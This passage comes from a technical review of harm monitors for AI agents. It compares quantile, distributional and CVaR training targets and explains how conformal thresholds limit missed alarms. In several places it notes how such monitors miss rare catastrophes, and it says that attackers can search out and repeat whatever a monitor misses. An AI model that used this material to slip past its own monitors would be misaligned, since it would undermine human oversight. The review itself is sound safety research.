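None of the following systems is an early warning monitor for harm. In the closest experiment with such a monitor, Kavumba and colleagues trained a version of StreamGuard on the median of 16 judge scores. The median is a quantile but not a tail-risk target.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) describes a reward model that predicts 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 qualities such as helpfulness. Reward models score finished replies so that developers can train a language model to write better ones. Dorka's model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two replies, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that predicts single values. On the safety part, it scored slightly lower, 91.1 against 92.2.

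Dorka then trained a language model with extra weight on low rewards. The low quantiles of its rewards rose, while the average stayed about the same as with ordinary training. Dorka used the same reward model for both training and measurement, so this is weak evidence that the language model gave fewer bad replies. The quantiles also describe how much ratings of one finished reply may vary, whereas a monitor must estimate how much the possible completions vary.

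*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trains probes on a language model's internal states to predict the quantiles of the numbers the model would generate. Training the probes to predict quantiles of the completions' outcome scores instead would give a quantile monitor. *DVPO* (2025) trains a quantile value model that learns from its own later predictions, but uses it to improve a language model rather than to monitor one.

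The closest application of quantile prediction to unfinished text is in mathematics. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) worked with process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. They sampled several completions from each prefix and recorded the share that reached the right answer. They then trained the reward models to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of that share.

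A cautious estimate of the success probability p is useful for deciding how many solutions to sample. For a 99% chance of at least one correct solution, the number needed is log(0.01)/log(1 − p), rounded up, which is 7 if p is 0.5 and 44 if p is 0.1. If a model predicts the average p, this formula gives too few samples whenever the true p is lower.

The mean squared error of the predicted probabilities fell from 0.414 to 0.069 for solutions by R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, to problems from AIME, a difficult competition. That result uses the median output, so it doesn't test the tails. On the easier MATH500 problems, using the 10% output reduced the number of samples by 69%, while accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 85.7%. On AIME, it reduced samples by only 4% and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 18.0%, though some of that drop may be chance because there were so few problems.

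Quantiles of the probability of harm differ from quantiles of harm. Suppose there are two groups of prefixes, and a monitor can't tell the prefixes within each group apart. In the first group, every prefix has a 5% risk of harm. In the second, 90% of prefixes have no risk and the other 10% have a 50% risk. The average risk is 5% in both groups, but the 0.95 quantile of the risk is 5% in the first and 50% in the second. These quantiles would be informative even if harm is binary, and they could show an operator where extra rollouts or human review would be most useful.

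However, sampling noise widens the spread of the labels. If every prefix has a true risk of 5% and the developer draws eight rollouts from each, about 6% of the prefixes get a label of 2/8 or more. The monitor then learns a 0.95 quantile of 0.25, five times the true risk.

In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) trained a similar model with 11 quantile levels and found that its quantiles crossed. On AIME, accuracy fell sharply when they chose the number of samples using levels above 0.8, the optimistic end of the range. Their alternative learns the whole quantile curve at once, and its quantiles can't cross. Its average pinball loss was 37% lower on MATH500 and 34% lower on AIME.

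The quantile regression they compared it with may have been weak, though. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, their version reduced the squared error by 58%, while Park and colleagues' version reduced it by 83%. This comparison is rough because the two teams also measured different errors for the original model.

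## Can a monitor learn the whole distribution of outcomes?

A monitor doesn't have to predict a mean, a quantile or a CVaR. It can predict how likely each outcome is, and the operator can calculate any of these numbers from the prediction. Suppose the safety judge uses four grades of harm, scored 0, 1, 10 and 100, and the monitor gives a prefix these probabilities:

| Harm score | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
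|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 7% | 2% | 1% |

The mean is 0.07 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.27. Q(0.95) is 1, because 90% of completions score 0 and 97% score 1 or less. The worst 5% of completions are the 1% that score 100, the 2% that score 10 and 2% that score 1, so CVaR(0.05) is (100 + 20 + 2) / 5 = 24.4.

If the operator later decides to count the top grade as 1,000, the mean becomes 10.27, and nobody has to retrain the monitor. Before training, the developers need to agree on which grade each finished run gets, but not on how much worse one grade is than another.

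If the judge's scores are binary, though, the distribution contains only one number, the probability of harm, and an ordinary monitor already predicts it.

### Training on how runs ended

The simplest method treats each grade as a class. Every recorded run has one final grade, which becomes the label for all its prefixes. As with binary labels, a monitor trained with cross-entropy learns the true probability of each grade given the prefix.

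Learning the whole distribution also avoids the problem that no loss has CVaR alone as its minimizer. If a monitor can't tell prefix B from an equally common prefix that always leads to a harm of 20, it learns the mixture of their outcomes, which gives the correct CVaR(0.05) of 28.

### Training on the next prediction

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards, offers another method. Its critics predict the future reward from each situation. In language model training, the critic is often a small extra output on the model, and it predicts the expected reward for a prefix, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued for predicting the whole distribution instead. They used an equation that relates each situation to the next one:

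Z(s) has the same distribution as r + γ Z(s′)

In the distributional Bellman equation, Z(s) has the same distribution as r + γZ(s′). For a monitor, Z(s) is the random amount of harm still to come after prefix s, r is the harm in the next step, s′ is the prefix after that step, and γ is a discount on later harm. If the judge scores only finished runs, r is 0 until the end and γ can be 1. The distribution for a prefix is then the average of the distributions for its possible successors, weighted by their probabilities. The Markov chain in *ProbGuard* uses the same rule for a binary outcome.

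During training on a recorded run, the monitor's predicted distribution of outcomes for the next prefix becomes the target for the current prefix. Bellemare and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge on the true distribution if the agent's behavior is fixed, but may never settle if the agent keeps changing in response to the predictions. A finished model's behavior is fixed, so monitoring it is the easier case.

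Training a monitor on its own later predictions lets it combine evidence from different prefixes. Suppose 990 runs reach the half-filled police form through a link and 10 through a search page, and the form leads to catastrophe 1% of the time. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 10 search runs ends in catastrophe, in which case a monitor trained only on their endings would probably learn that this route is safe. If it learns from its own prediction for the form, it benefits from all 1,000 runs. However, it must recognize the form as the same situation on both routes, which is harder when the prefix includes everything the agent did to get there.

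The disadvantage is that errors spread. If the monitor puts the risk at the form at 0.1% instead of 1%, that error carries into its estimate for every earlier prefix that leads there, even when the recorded endings contradict it. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) describes a similar choice for language agents. Sampling several continuations takes a lot of compute, but critics that pass outcomes back tend to compare actions unreliably when feedback is sparse.

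### Why CVaR cannot be averaged backwards

A developer might try to save effort by passing back only the CVaR. Suppose a prefix leads with equal chance to a safe branch, where no run causes harm, or to a risky branch, where 20% of runs end in a harm of 100. Averaging over the branches gives the right mean but the wrong CVaR:

| | Safe branch | Risky branch | Average of branches | True value at the start |
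|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm 100 | 0% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR(0.1) | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Q(0.85) | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

The worst tenth of all runs comes entirely from the risky branch, but the average counts the worst tenth of the safe branch as half of the tail.

Averaging the branches' CVaRs can underestimate the starting prefix's CVaR but never overestimate it, so it can make a prefix look safer than it is. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula finds CVaR by choosing the cutoff that gives the smallest result. Averaging allows a different cutoff for each branch, while the prefix's CVaR has to use one cutoff for both. For the same reason, a correct CVaR score tends to fall as a run goes on. Here it starts at 100 and moves to 0 or 100, an average of 50, while the average of the mean scores stays at 10.

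A monitor that passes back the whole distribution gets the right CVaR because it mixes the two branches before calculating it. At the start, the mixed distribution has a 10% chance of harm 100.

Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that, among averages of some function of the outcome, moments (the averages of Z, Z² and so on) are the only ones a learner can in general pass back exactly without storing anything else. It can't pass back quantiles exactly either. The result covers settings with rewards at every step and discounting. If the judge scores only finished runs, the learner can pass back the average of any function of H exactly, including the probability of each grade.

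That allows a shortcut for CVaR. Bourigault and colleagues use the cutoff for the whole process and pass back the average amount by which outcomes exceed it. In the example, the cutoff at the start is Q(0.9) = 0. The average excess is 0 in the safe branch and 20 in the risky one, so it is 10 at the start. Dividing that by 0.1 gives the correct CVaR of 100. If harm builds up during a run, the remaining cutoff shrinks by the harm already done.

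### Plans that change halfway

Even with a perfect distribution, decisions based on CVaR can contradict each other over time. Suppose the agent in the example is moving a database, and halting it in the risky branch would leave damaged records, a harm of 60. The operator wants the lowest CVaR(0.2):

| Plan for the risky branch | CVaR(0.2) at the start | CVaR(0.2) in the risky branch |
|---|---|---|
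| Let the agent continue | 50 | 100 |
| Halt it | 60 | 60 |

At the start, the best plan is to let the agent continue whatever happens. Once the agent is in the risky branch, the best choice is to halt it, even though the plan already allowed for this branch. With the mean, continuing is better both times because its mean is lower, at 10 against 30 at the start and 20 against 60 in the risky branch.

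The reversal violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) explains that, under this axiom, someone who prefers X to Y should also prefer a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z. Here Z is the safe branch, and mixing it in reverses the preference.

An operator can avoid the reversal by keeping the cutoff calculated at the start. With a cutoff of 0, the agent in the risky branch compares average excesses of 20 and 60, so it continues as planned. This suits an operator who wants to limit the CVaR of all runs from the start. For an alarm, recalculating the CVaR for each prefix seems more sensible, because the safe branch is no longer possible once a run has entered the risky one. But limiting each recalculated score is not the same as limiting the CVaR of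 all runs.

### C51, QR-DQN and IQN

A network can't output an arbitrary distribution, so each algorithm simplifies it, and each simplification can lose a catastrophe in a different way.

C51, the algorithm that Bellemare and colleagues introduced, fixes 51 outcome values and learns their probabilities. An update has four steps:

1. Predict the probabilities of the 51 values for the next situation.
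2. Multiply each value by the discount and add the immediate reward.
3. Where a moved value falls between two of the fixed values, divide its probability between them, with more going to the closer one.
4. Train the current prediction on the result with cross-entropy.

Step 3 preserves the mean but widens the distribution. If the fixed values are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, a certain harm of 10 becomes a 60% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 25. The mean is still 10, but CVaR(0.05) rises from 10 to 25. A monitor avoids this error if its fixed values are the judge's own grades and the score comes only at the end.

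The fixed range is more dangerous. In C51, it runs from −10 to 10, and values outside it count as the nearest endpoint. Bellemare and colleagues chose this range from early experiments on five games. If a developer chose a monitor's range from ordinary runs, its upper limit could be well below the worst harm, which would have the same effect as capping the judge's scale.

QR-DQN, introduced in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017), instead fixes the probabilities and learns the values. For each action, the network outputs 200 values, each representing 0.5% of outcomes, and learns them with a version of the pinball loss. Training adjusts each value using all 200 values predicted for the next situation, treating each of those as a possible outcome.

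If the monitor had ten outputs instead of 200, the safe branch in the earlier example would have ten zeros, and the risky branch would have eight zeros and two values of 100. Pooling them gives 18 zeros and two values of 100. The monitor therefore learns to output nine zeros and one 100 for the starting prefix, which is the right distribution.

QR-DQN doesn't need a preset range of outcomes, but its 200 outputs can't represent very small probabilities. The highest output is the quantile at 0.9975, so a catastrophe with a probability below 0.25% leaves every output at 0. Rounding errors can also build up. Suppose a branch has a 0.4% risk of harm 100. Only its highest output is 100, which represents a risk of 0.5% because each output covers 1/200 of the distribution. If a quarter of runs enter this branch and the others are safe, the risk at the earlier prefix is 0.1%, but all its outputs are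 0. A monitor that predicted the mean could still output 0.1.

An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes a quantile level as input and outputs the value at that level. To estimate CVaR(0.05) for harm, the operator evaluates the network at many levels between 0.95 and 1 and averages the outputs. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this method for an agent's costs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the same network can estimate other risk measures by changing only the choice of levels or weights.

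IQN has no fixed grid of quantile levels, but it may learn the extreme tail slowly. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues found that sampling eight random levels per update gave most of the gain in game scores. With eight levels, about 8% of updates include one above 0.99. A developer interested in rare catastrophes could sample high levels more often.

### When the tail shrinks on the way back

QR-DQN's more successful version smooths the pinball loss, using a squared error for errors of up to 1 and a linear one beyond that. This can be a problem for a monitor with harm scores between 0 and 1, because no error is then larger than 1 and the whole loss is a squared error, weighted differently for guesses that are too low and too high. The monitor then learns expectiles instead of quantiles. Expectiles generalize the mean in the way that quantiles generalize the median. With a 1% chance of harm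 1 and otherwise no harm, the 0.95 quantile is 0, but the 0.95 expectile is about 0.16.

Expectiles are valid summaries of a distribution, but they are not possible outcomes. Rowland and colleagues showed that when an algorithm treats them as outcomes and passes them back, the distribution narrows at each step until almost nothing is left of its tails. To correct this, they construct a distribution that has the predicted expectiles and pass that back instead. This greatly reduced the error in a chain of 15 states, and a similar correction worked for smoothed quantiles. A developer can also use the unsmoothed loss or train directly on final outcomes.

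In theory, more outputs reduce the error. Rowland and colleagues prove an error bound for quantile methods that is inversely proportional to the number of quantiles. But with 200 quantiles, a discount of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 302, while returns can only lie between −100 and 100. The bound also applies to the average error over all quantiles, so even a small bound would allow a large error in the highest quantile.

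Missing the tails of a distribution can change which action a method chooses. Rowland and colleagues constructed a choice between two actions, one with a long tail of high rewards and one with a long tail of low rewards. The categorical and quantile methods both chose the action with the lower mean, the categorical method because its range left out some outcomes and the quantile method because it had too few quantiles to capture the tails.

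### Better agents or better warnings?

Most evidence for distributional learning comes from training agents. On 57 Atari games, DQN, which predicts only the mean, had a median score of 79% of human performance. The median was 178% for C51, 211% for QR-DQN and 218% for IQN, which all predict a distribution. Learning the distribution evidently helped the networks learn, but because all four agents chose their actions by the predicted mean, these scores don't show whether the predicted tails were accurate.

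The same distinction applies to language models. *DVPO* trains a critic that predicts a distribution of future reward at every token. The critic averages three sets of 200 quantiles to reduce noise. One extra loss term penalizes it if its low-reward tail is more spread out than the target's, because the developers regard many low rewards as noise. Another penalizes it if its high-reward tail is too narrow, to encourage exploration. The language model itself learns from the mean of the predicted distribution.

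The developers trained Qwen3-8B on questions with unreliable answer labels and measured its accuracy on seven science and mathematics tests:

| Critic | After training on science | After training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (PPO, a standard method) | 37.3% | 34.7% |
| Lowest of several predictions | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| *DVPO* | 39.6% | 39.7% |

The model scored 34.6% before this training. Predicting a distribution did not produce the full gain by itself. With quantile regression alone, the science-trained model reached 36.6%, less than with the ordinary critic. The rest of the gain came from the added loss terms. Using 500 quantiles instead of 200 reduced accuracy from 39.6% to 37.6%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since one of the tests, AIME24, has only 30 problems.

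*DVPO*'s treatment of the tails would be backwards for a monitor. Catastrophes belong to the low-reward tail, and *DVPO* penalizes spreading that tail too far but not making it too narrow, which would push a monitor toward missing them. *DVPO* also compares quantiles one level at a time instead of pooling them. In the ten-output example, training each level on the same level of the next prediction would give the starting prefix two values of 100 instead of one, doubling its predicted risk to 20%. The error would be smaller if the targets relied more on actual rewards than on later predictions.

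*PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses distributions of returns to help language model agents plan when actions can fail. The agent searches a tree of possible actions and stores a set of quantiles for the return from each one. It completed 37.8% of 45 travel-planning tasks with random delays, compared with 23.4% for the best competing method. On ten shopping tasks, the success rates were 50% and 30%. With means in place of the distributions, the agent failed to find the best plan in one cooking task and learned more slowly in a household task.

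By default, PlanU also ranks actions by the mean of the distribution, plus a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. Deng and colleagues mention an alternative that adds the gap between the 0.9 and 0.1 quantiles, which would make the search favor uncertain actions. That may help exploration, but a harm monitor needs to treat a wide gap as a possible danger.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) uses a critic that produces text instead of numbers. The critic learns to describe possible futures, using a version of the Bellman update for language, and then explains how good an action is in expectation. A reviewer could use the description to see what might go wrong, but it doesn't directly give a probability that an operator could compare with a threshold.

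The critic in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) is closer to a harm monitor because it predicts future safety costs. It learns evenly spaced quantiles of those costs from several recorded steps plus its own prediction of what follows, and it provides both the mean and the upper tail. But it works with walking robots, whose falls and collisions are much easier to produce in simulation than an AI agent's rare catastrophes.

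None of these language model experiments sets an alarm threshold on the predicted tail or measures how many harmful runs it would catch. To use such a critic as a monitor, a developer would have to train it on harm scores and on runs from the finished model, then compare it, at the same false-alarm rate, with a monitor that predicts the mean.

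## What do conformal bounds guarantee?

Whatever a monitor predicts, its operator has to set a threshold, and accurate predictions don't make that choice easy. Suppose 99% of runs carry a 0.5% risk of harm and the other 1% carry a 50% risk, and the monitor reports these risks exactly. Even a threshold as low as 1% would miss about half of the harmful runs, because the low-risk group is so large that it produces about as many harmful runs as the high-risk group. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers to show that accurate probabilities don't limit false alarms either.

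Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, use a calibration set to put a proven limit on an error rate. Some set the monitor's threshold, and others widen its prediction. They work with any trained monitor, so they supplement the training target rather than replace it.

The basic argument depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a developer has 19 harmful runs, records the monitor's highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the lowest of these 19 scores. If the next harmful run comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. The monitor misses it only if it ranks below the other 19, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 20.

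The guarantee on the miss rate holds even if the monitor is useless. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, tested a warning system for a robot that picks up objects. With misses limited to 5%, the system had a false-alarm rate of 11%. When they replaced its scores with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to 90–95%. A better training target therefore reduces the false alarms needed to meet the guarantee, but doesn't make the guarantee stronger.

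### Conformal risk control, step by step

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the argument from simple misses to other kinds of loss. Schirmer and colleagues apply their method to language model monitors. With scores that rise with harm, the procedure for limiting the miss rate to ε is:

1. Collect n harmful runs that the monitor did not train on.
2. Record the monitor's highest score in each run.
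3. For each possible threshold, count the number k of these runs that the monitor would miss.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The extra 1 stands for the next harmful run, which the rule counts as a miss. A developer who could already see that run would choose a threshold that misses at most a share ε of all n + 1 runs. Each of those runs is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of missing the new one would be at most ε. The actual rule always counts the new run as a miss, so its threshold is never higher than that developer's, and the same bound holds.

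To limit false alarms, the developer counts them on harmless runs and chooses the lowest threshold that passes. With 200 harmless runs and a limit of 5%, the rule allows 9 false alarms, because (9 + 1)/(200 + 1) is just under 5%. The plain rule in the first section allowed 10.

The limit applies to the miss rate averaged over calibration sets as well as new runs (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). A developer has only one calibration set, and the true miss rate for that set may exceed the limit. With 99 harmful runs in each calibration set and a limit of 1%, the true miss rate is above 1% for about 37% of calibration sets (0.99^99) and above 3% for about 5%.

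Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter variant. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the miss rate at each threshold, then chooses the highest threshold at which this bound is within the limit. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of calibration sets lead to a miss rate above the limit. They suggest this variant when a single failure has serious consequences and there is enough data.

### How many catastrophes does calibration need?

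Even a monitor that misses none of the n calibration runs (k = 0) satisfies the rule only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε. For a limit of 1%, n must be at least 99. If one run in 10,000 is catastrophic, a developer would have to collect about 990,000 ordinary runs to get 99 catastrophes.

The stricter variant needs more runs. A monitor with a true miss rate of ε would catch all n runs with probability (1 − ε)^n, and n must be large enough to make this at most 5%. Sadhuka and colleagues derive the same condition for false alarms.

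| Limit on misses | Catastrophes needed, on average | Catastrophes needed, with 95% confidence | Ordinary runs needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 90,000 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 190,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 990,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 9,990,000 |

With too few catastrophes, a monitor can meet the limit only by raising some alarms regardless of the score. Luo and colleagues prove that, with n catastrophes and a miss-rate limit of ε, rules based on the order of the scores then have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. With 49 catastrophes and a limit of 1%, that is 50%. The threshold alone guarantees only a 2% miss rate, so the monitor has to raise an alarm on a random half of all runs to guarantee 1%.

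The sample doesn't have to contain catastrophes at their natural rate, though. Luo and colleagues note that the calculation uses only the unsafe examples, so a developer can deliberately collect more of them. Ninety-nine catastrophes that the developer provoked or generated would be enough if they resembled the ones that happen in use, but that is hard to check for rare failures.

Conformal risk control can also account for severity. Let the loss be H, the harm from the run, if the monitor raises no alarm in time, and 0 if it does. The calibration set now includes harmless runs, and the extra 1 in the rule becomes B, the worst possible harm. To keep the average harm per run at or below 0.01, the developer needs at least 9,999 runs when B is 100 and at least 999,999 when B is 10,000. If harm has no upper limit, the method gives no guarantee. If the judge's scale has a cap, the guarantee covers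 harm only up to that cap.

A developer can also count an alarm after the onset as a miss. Otherwise, a late alarm satisfies the guarantee even though it gives no warning. Counting late alarms as misses requires calibration runs labeled with the onset as well as the outcome.

The proof requires that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss. This can fail if halting an agent itself does damage, as in the example where an alarm leaves a database half moved. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the loss can then exceed the limit by almost any amount. Their simplest remedy is to assign each threshold the worst loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the requirement with a weaker one, stability, which roughly means that adding one more run to the calibration set would barely change the result.

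### One threshold or a running test?

A fixed threshold looks at one score at a time. E-valuator, the method that Sadhuka and colleagues developed, weighs the whole history of scores in a run. After each step t it calculates

M_t = p₀(scores so far) / p₁(scores so far),

where p₀ is the probability of seeing these scores in a run that fails and p₁ the probability in a run that succeeds. If each new score is twice as likely in failing runs, the ratio goes from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and 32. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/0.05 = 20, which here happens at the fifth step.

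In successful runs, the ratio averages 1 at every step. A theorem called Ville's inequality implies that the ratio reaches 20 in at most 5% of successful runs, however long they last. The operator can therefore check it after every step and stop at any time without exceeding the limit.

The true probabilities are unknown, so E-valuator estimates the ratio with a small classifier for each step. Errors in these estimates can break the guarantee. A second version therefore sets the threshold using the highest ratio from each of a set of successful runs. The resulting limit holds at a chosen confidence level.

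Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with a single threshold on the raw scores, set by either of their two rules. All the monitors received the same scores. In the mathematics test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved problems while another model rated each step. In the red-teaming test, people tried to get harmful replies from a language model over several turns, and the safety classifier Llama Guard scored the conversation after each turn. The third test used the FineHarm dataset and the monitor that Li and colleagues had trained on it.

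| Test | False alarms within the limit | Caught the most failures | Earliest alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | All except the first E-valuator, at limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral | First E-valuator, at low limits | Single threshold |
| Red teaming | All | Second E-valuator | Single threshold |
| FineHarm | All | Single threshold | Single threshold |

In mathematics, the single thresholds flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, and E-valuator flagged them much later. Results also depended on where the scores came from. The single thresholds caught nearly all harmful replies on FineHarm, where the scoring model had trained on similar data, but fewer than 80% in the red-teaming test.

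The delay figures include only the failures each monitor caught. A monitor that catches only obvious failures can therefore look faster than one that also catches difficult ones. Like Li and colleagues' 18% figure, the delays are measured from the start of the run rather than from the onset.

Sadhuka and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in their own tests. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, they set the false-alarm limit at 40%. E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs, after 3.2 steps on average, while a single threshold with a similar guarantee caught 36%, after 4.3 steps. But the single threshold had a false-alarm rate of only 12%, compared with 31% for E-valuator. The single threshold's rate was probably so far below the limit because many runs had identical scores, which left few places to put a threshold. Some of E-valuator's advantage may therefore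 come from raising more alarms.

Neither study shows that one approach is better in general. For rare catastrophes, E-valuator has the drawback that it needs failing runs to learn p₀, while a single threshold with a false-alarm limit needs only harmless runs.

### Correcting a predicted quantile

When too many held-out outcomes exceed a monitor's predicted quantile, a calibration set can correct the predictions. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, do this by shifting them. They calculate intervals with a lower and an upper end, but a harm monitor needs only the upper one:

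1. Train the monitor to predict Q(0.95) with the pinball loss.
2. On each calibration run, calculate the outcome score minus the prediction.
3. Sort these errors. With 99 runs, take the 95th smallest.
4. Add this number to every future prediction.

If the 95th smallest error is 8, a prefix that scored 20 gets a corrected prediction of 28. By the same ranking argument as before, the outcome of a new run has at least a 95% chance of being at or below its corrected prediction. The calibration set should contain only one prefix from each run, because prefixes from the same run share an ending and don't count as separate evidence.

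In a simulated example where intervals were meant to contain 90% of outcomes, those of Romano and colleagues had an average length of 1.99, compared with 2.91 for a standard conformal method that starts from a predicted mean. Both methods' intervals contained about 91% of outcomes. Romano and colleagues' intervals were shorter on average because they used trained quantiles, which let an interval be narrow where outcomes vary little and wide where they vary a lot.

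The correction adds the same constant to every prediction. Suppose 1% of runs end in a harm of 100, and the monitor has learned to predict 0 for every prefix at τ = 0.995. The corrected prediction is then 100 for every prefix. This is a valid upper bound, but the operator can't use it to tell which runs are dangerous. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the scores, so it affects alarms in the same way as lowering the threshold.

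### Limiting the tail over all replies

Chen and colleagues limit the CVaR of all the replies that a system gives to its users, rather than the CVaR of one prefix's completions. Their method filters finished replies:

1. For each calibration prompt, sample a set of replies and have people rate the harm in each.
2. For each possible cutoff, keep the replies whose automatic harm score is below it, and record the worst human rating among them.
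3. Calculate the CVaR of these worst ratings over all prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the highest cutoff for which the result is within the limit, at that cutoff and at every lower one.

When deployed, the system draws replies until one scores below the cutoff, or declines to answer. The guarantee applies to any reply that passes, because step 2 counted the worst one. The same steps work for a mean, a single quantile or any other weighted average of quantiles. The guarantee holds even if the automatic score disagrees with the human ratings, but the system then has to discard more replies.

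The main version relies on a normal approximation for the margin, so its guarantee is exact only in the limit of many prompts. The proof also assumes that the ratings vary continuously, but most harm scores are exactly 0. Chen and colleagues describe two more conservative versions that are valid for any number of prompts, but these can be almost useless far out in the tail. One treats every quantile above 1 − √(log(2/δ)/2n) as the worst score on the scale, where n is the number of prompts and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, this affects the top 1.75%, so the bound for CVaR(0.01) is the top of the scale regardless of the data. A developer would need about 1.8 million prompts to get a better bound for CVaR(0.001).

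The team tested the method with toxic replies from Llama 2 7B to 10,000 prompts, using 60% of the prompts for calibration. They limited the CVaR of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of replies. All three versions of the method kept the CVaR within the limit, and the main version discarded the fewest replies. The team used a toxicity classifier in place of human raters and a deliberately biased copy of it for the automatic scores. These tests support the mathematics, but the worst 10% of replies are much more common than a catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 runs.

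Filtering can block a chat reply before anyone reads it, but it is too late once an agent has submitted a false accusation. The same method could be adapted to an early warning monitor. In step 2, the developer would record the harm of each run in which the monitor raised no alarm, and 0 for each run that it stopped in time. The result would limit the CVaR over all runs. Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether CVaR also has the weaker kind of guarantee, which averages over calibration sets.

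### Which harmful runs does the monitor miss?

A limit on the miss rate applies to all harmful runs together, whatever their severity. Suppose 1,000 harmful runs include 980 nuisances and 20 catastrophes. A monitor that catches every nuisance and misses every catastrophe has a miss rate of 2%, so it meets a 2% limit. A monitor trained on a compressed severity scale could easily behave this way, and setting a conformal threshold would not change how it ranks runs.

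The standard fix is to calibrate each group separately, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. Luo and colleagues use it to separate safe from unsafe situations. A developer could also treat catastrophes as their own group, but would then need 99 catastrophes for a limit of 1%, and the 980 nuisances wouldn't count toward the 99.

If the operator knows a run's group before it starts, for example because the agent has access to a payment tool, each group can have its own threshold. The severity of a run's outcome isn't known in advance, so runs that end in nuisances and runs that end in catastrophes have to share one threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that choosing the most cautious of the separate thresholds keeps every group within its limit. The group with the hardest cases to detect then determines the false-alarm rate for all runs.

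Even a separate limit on missed catastrophes holds only overall, not for each prefix. A monitor could meet this limit while catching every catastrophe that begins on a web form and none that begins in an email. An operator looking at one half-filled form therefore can't infer from the overall limit how likely the monitor is to miss a catastrophe there.

Luo and colleagues also explain that their guarantee makes a miss unlikely in each unsafe case but allows misses to be correlated. They consider this acceptable for a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. An AI developer that runs millions of copies of one model is in the company's position. In the driving data they examined, the miss rate varied little between random splits, so the misses were not strongly correlated.

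### When deployment differs from calibration

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. A new version of the agent, a new tool or a new kind of attack can break this assumption. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of familiar harmful runs, but 5% of the harmful runs in deployment are a new kind that it always misses. The overall miss rate is then about 6%. Attackers raise this rate further by looking for whatever the monitor misses and repeating it.

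If the developer knows how the mix of tasks has changed, reweighting can restore the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues weight each calibration run and the new run by how common that kind of task is in deployment, divided by how common it is in calibration. The new run's share of the total weight then replaces 1/(n + 1) in the rule. Suppose 99 harmful calibration runs each have a weight of 1, and the new run has a weight of 10 because its kind of task is ten times as common in deployment as in calibration. Even if the monitor misses none of the 99, the new run's share is 10/109, or about 9%. That exceeds a limit of 1%, so the monitor has to raise an alarm. An alarm is a sensible response to an unfamiliar task, but the method requires accurate weights and can't account for a kind of task that never appeared in calibration.

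Online recalibration adjusts the threshold as labelled outcomes come in, so the operator doesn't need to know what has changed. For a limit of 1%, an operator could lower the threshold by 0.099 after each harmful run the monitor misses and raise it by 0.001 after each one it catches. Over a long period, the threshold can stay within its range only if the monitor misses about one harmful run in 100.

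That suits frequent, minor harms. For catastrophes, the threshold would adjust only after the monitor had missed one, and if one run in 10,000 were catastrophic, it would hardly change between catastrophes. The operator also wouldn't see the outcome of a halted run, and would have to finish it in a mock-up to find out whether the alarm was right. Schirmer and colleagues mention related methods that track whether a deployed model's error rate has risen above a limit, some of them without labels. An operator could use these to decide when to recalibrate, but would need new harmful runs to do it.

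### A limit on false alarms leaves misses open

Many monitors with conformal guarantees limit only false alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such monitor, Hide-and-Seek, for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It learns from recordings labeled only by whether the robot succeeded, with no label for where a failure began. One part of the training loss pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. A second part finds the sharpest rise in the score and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

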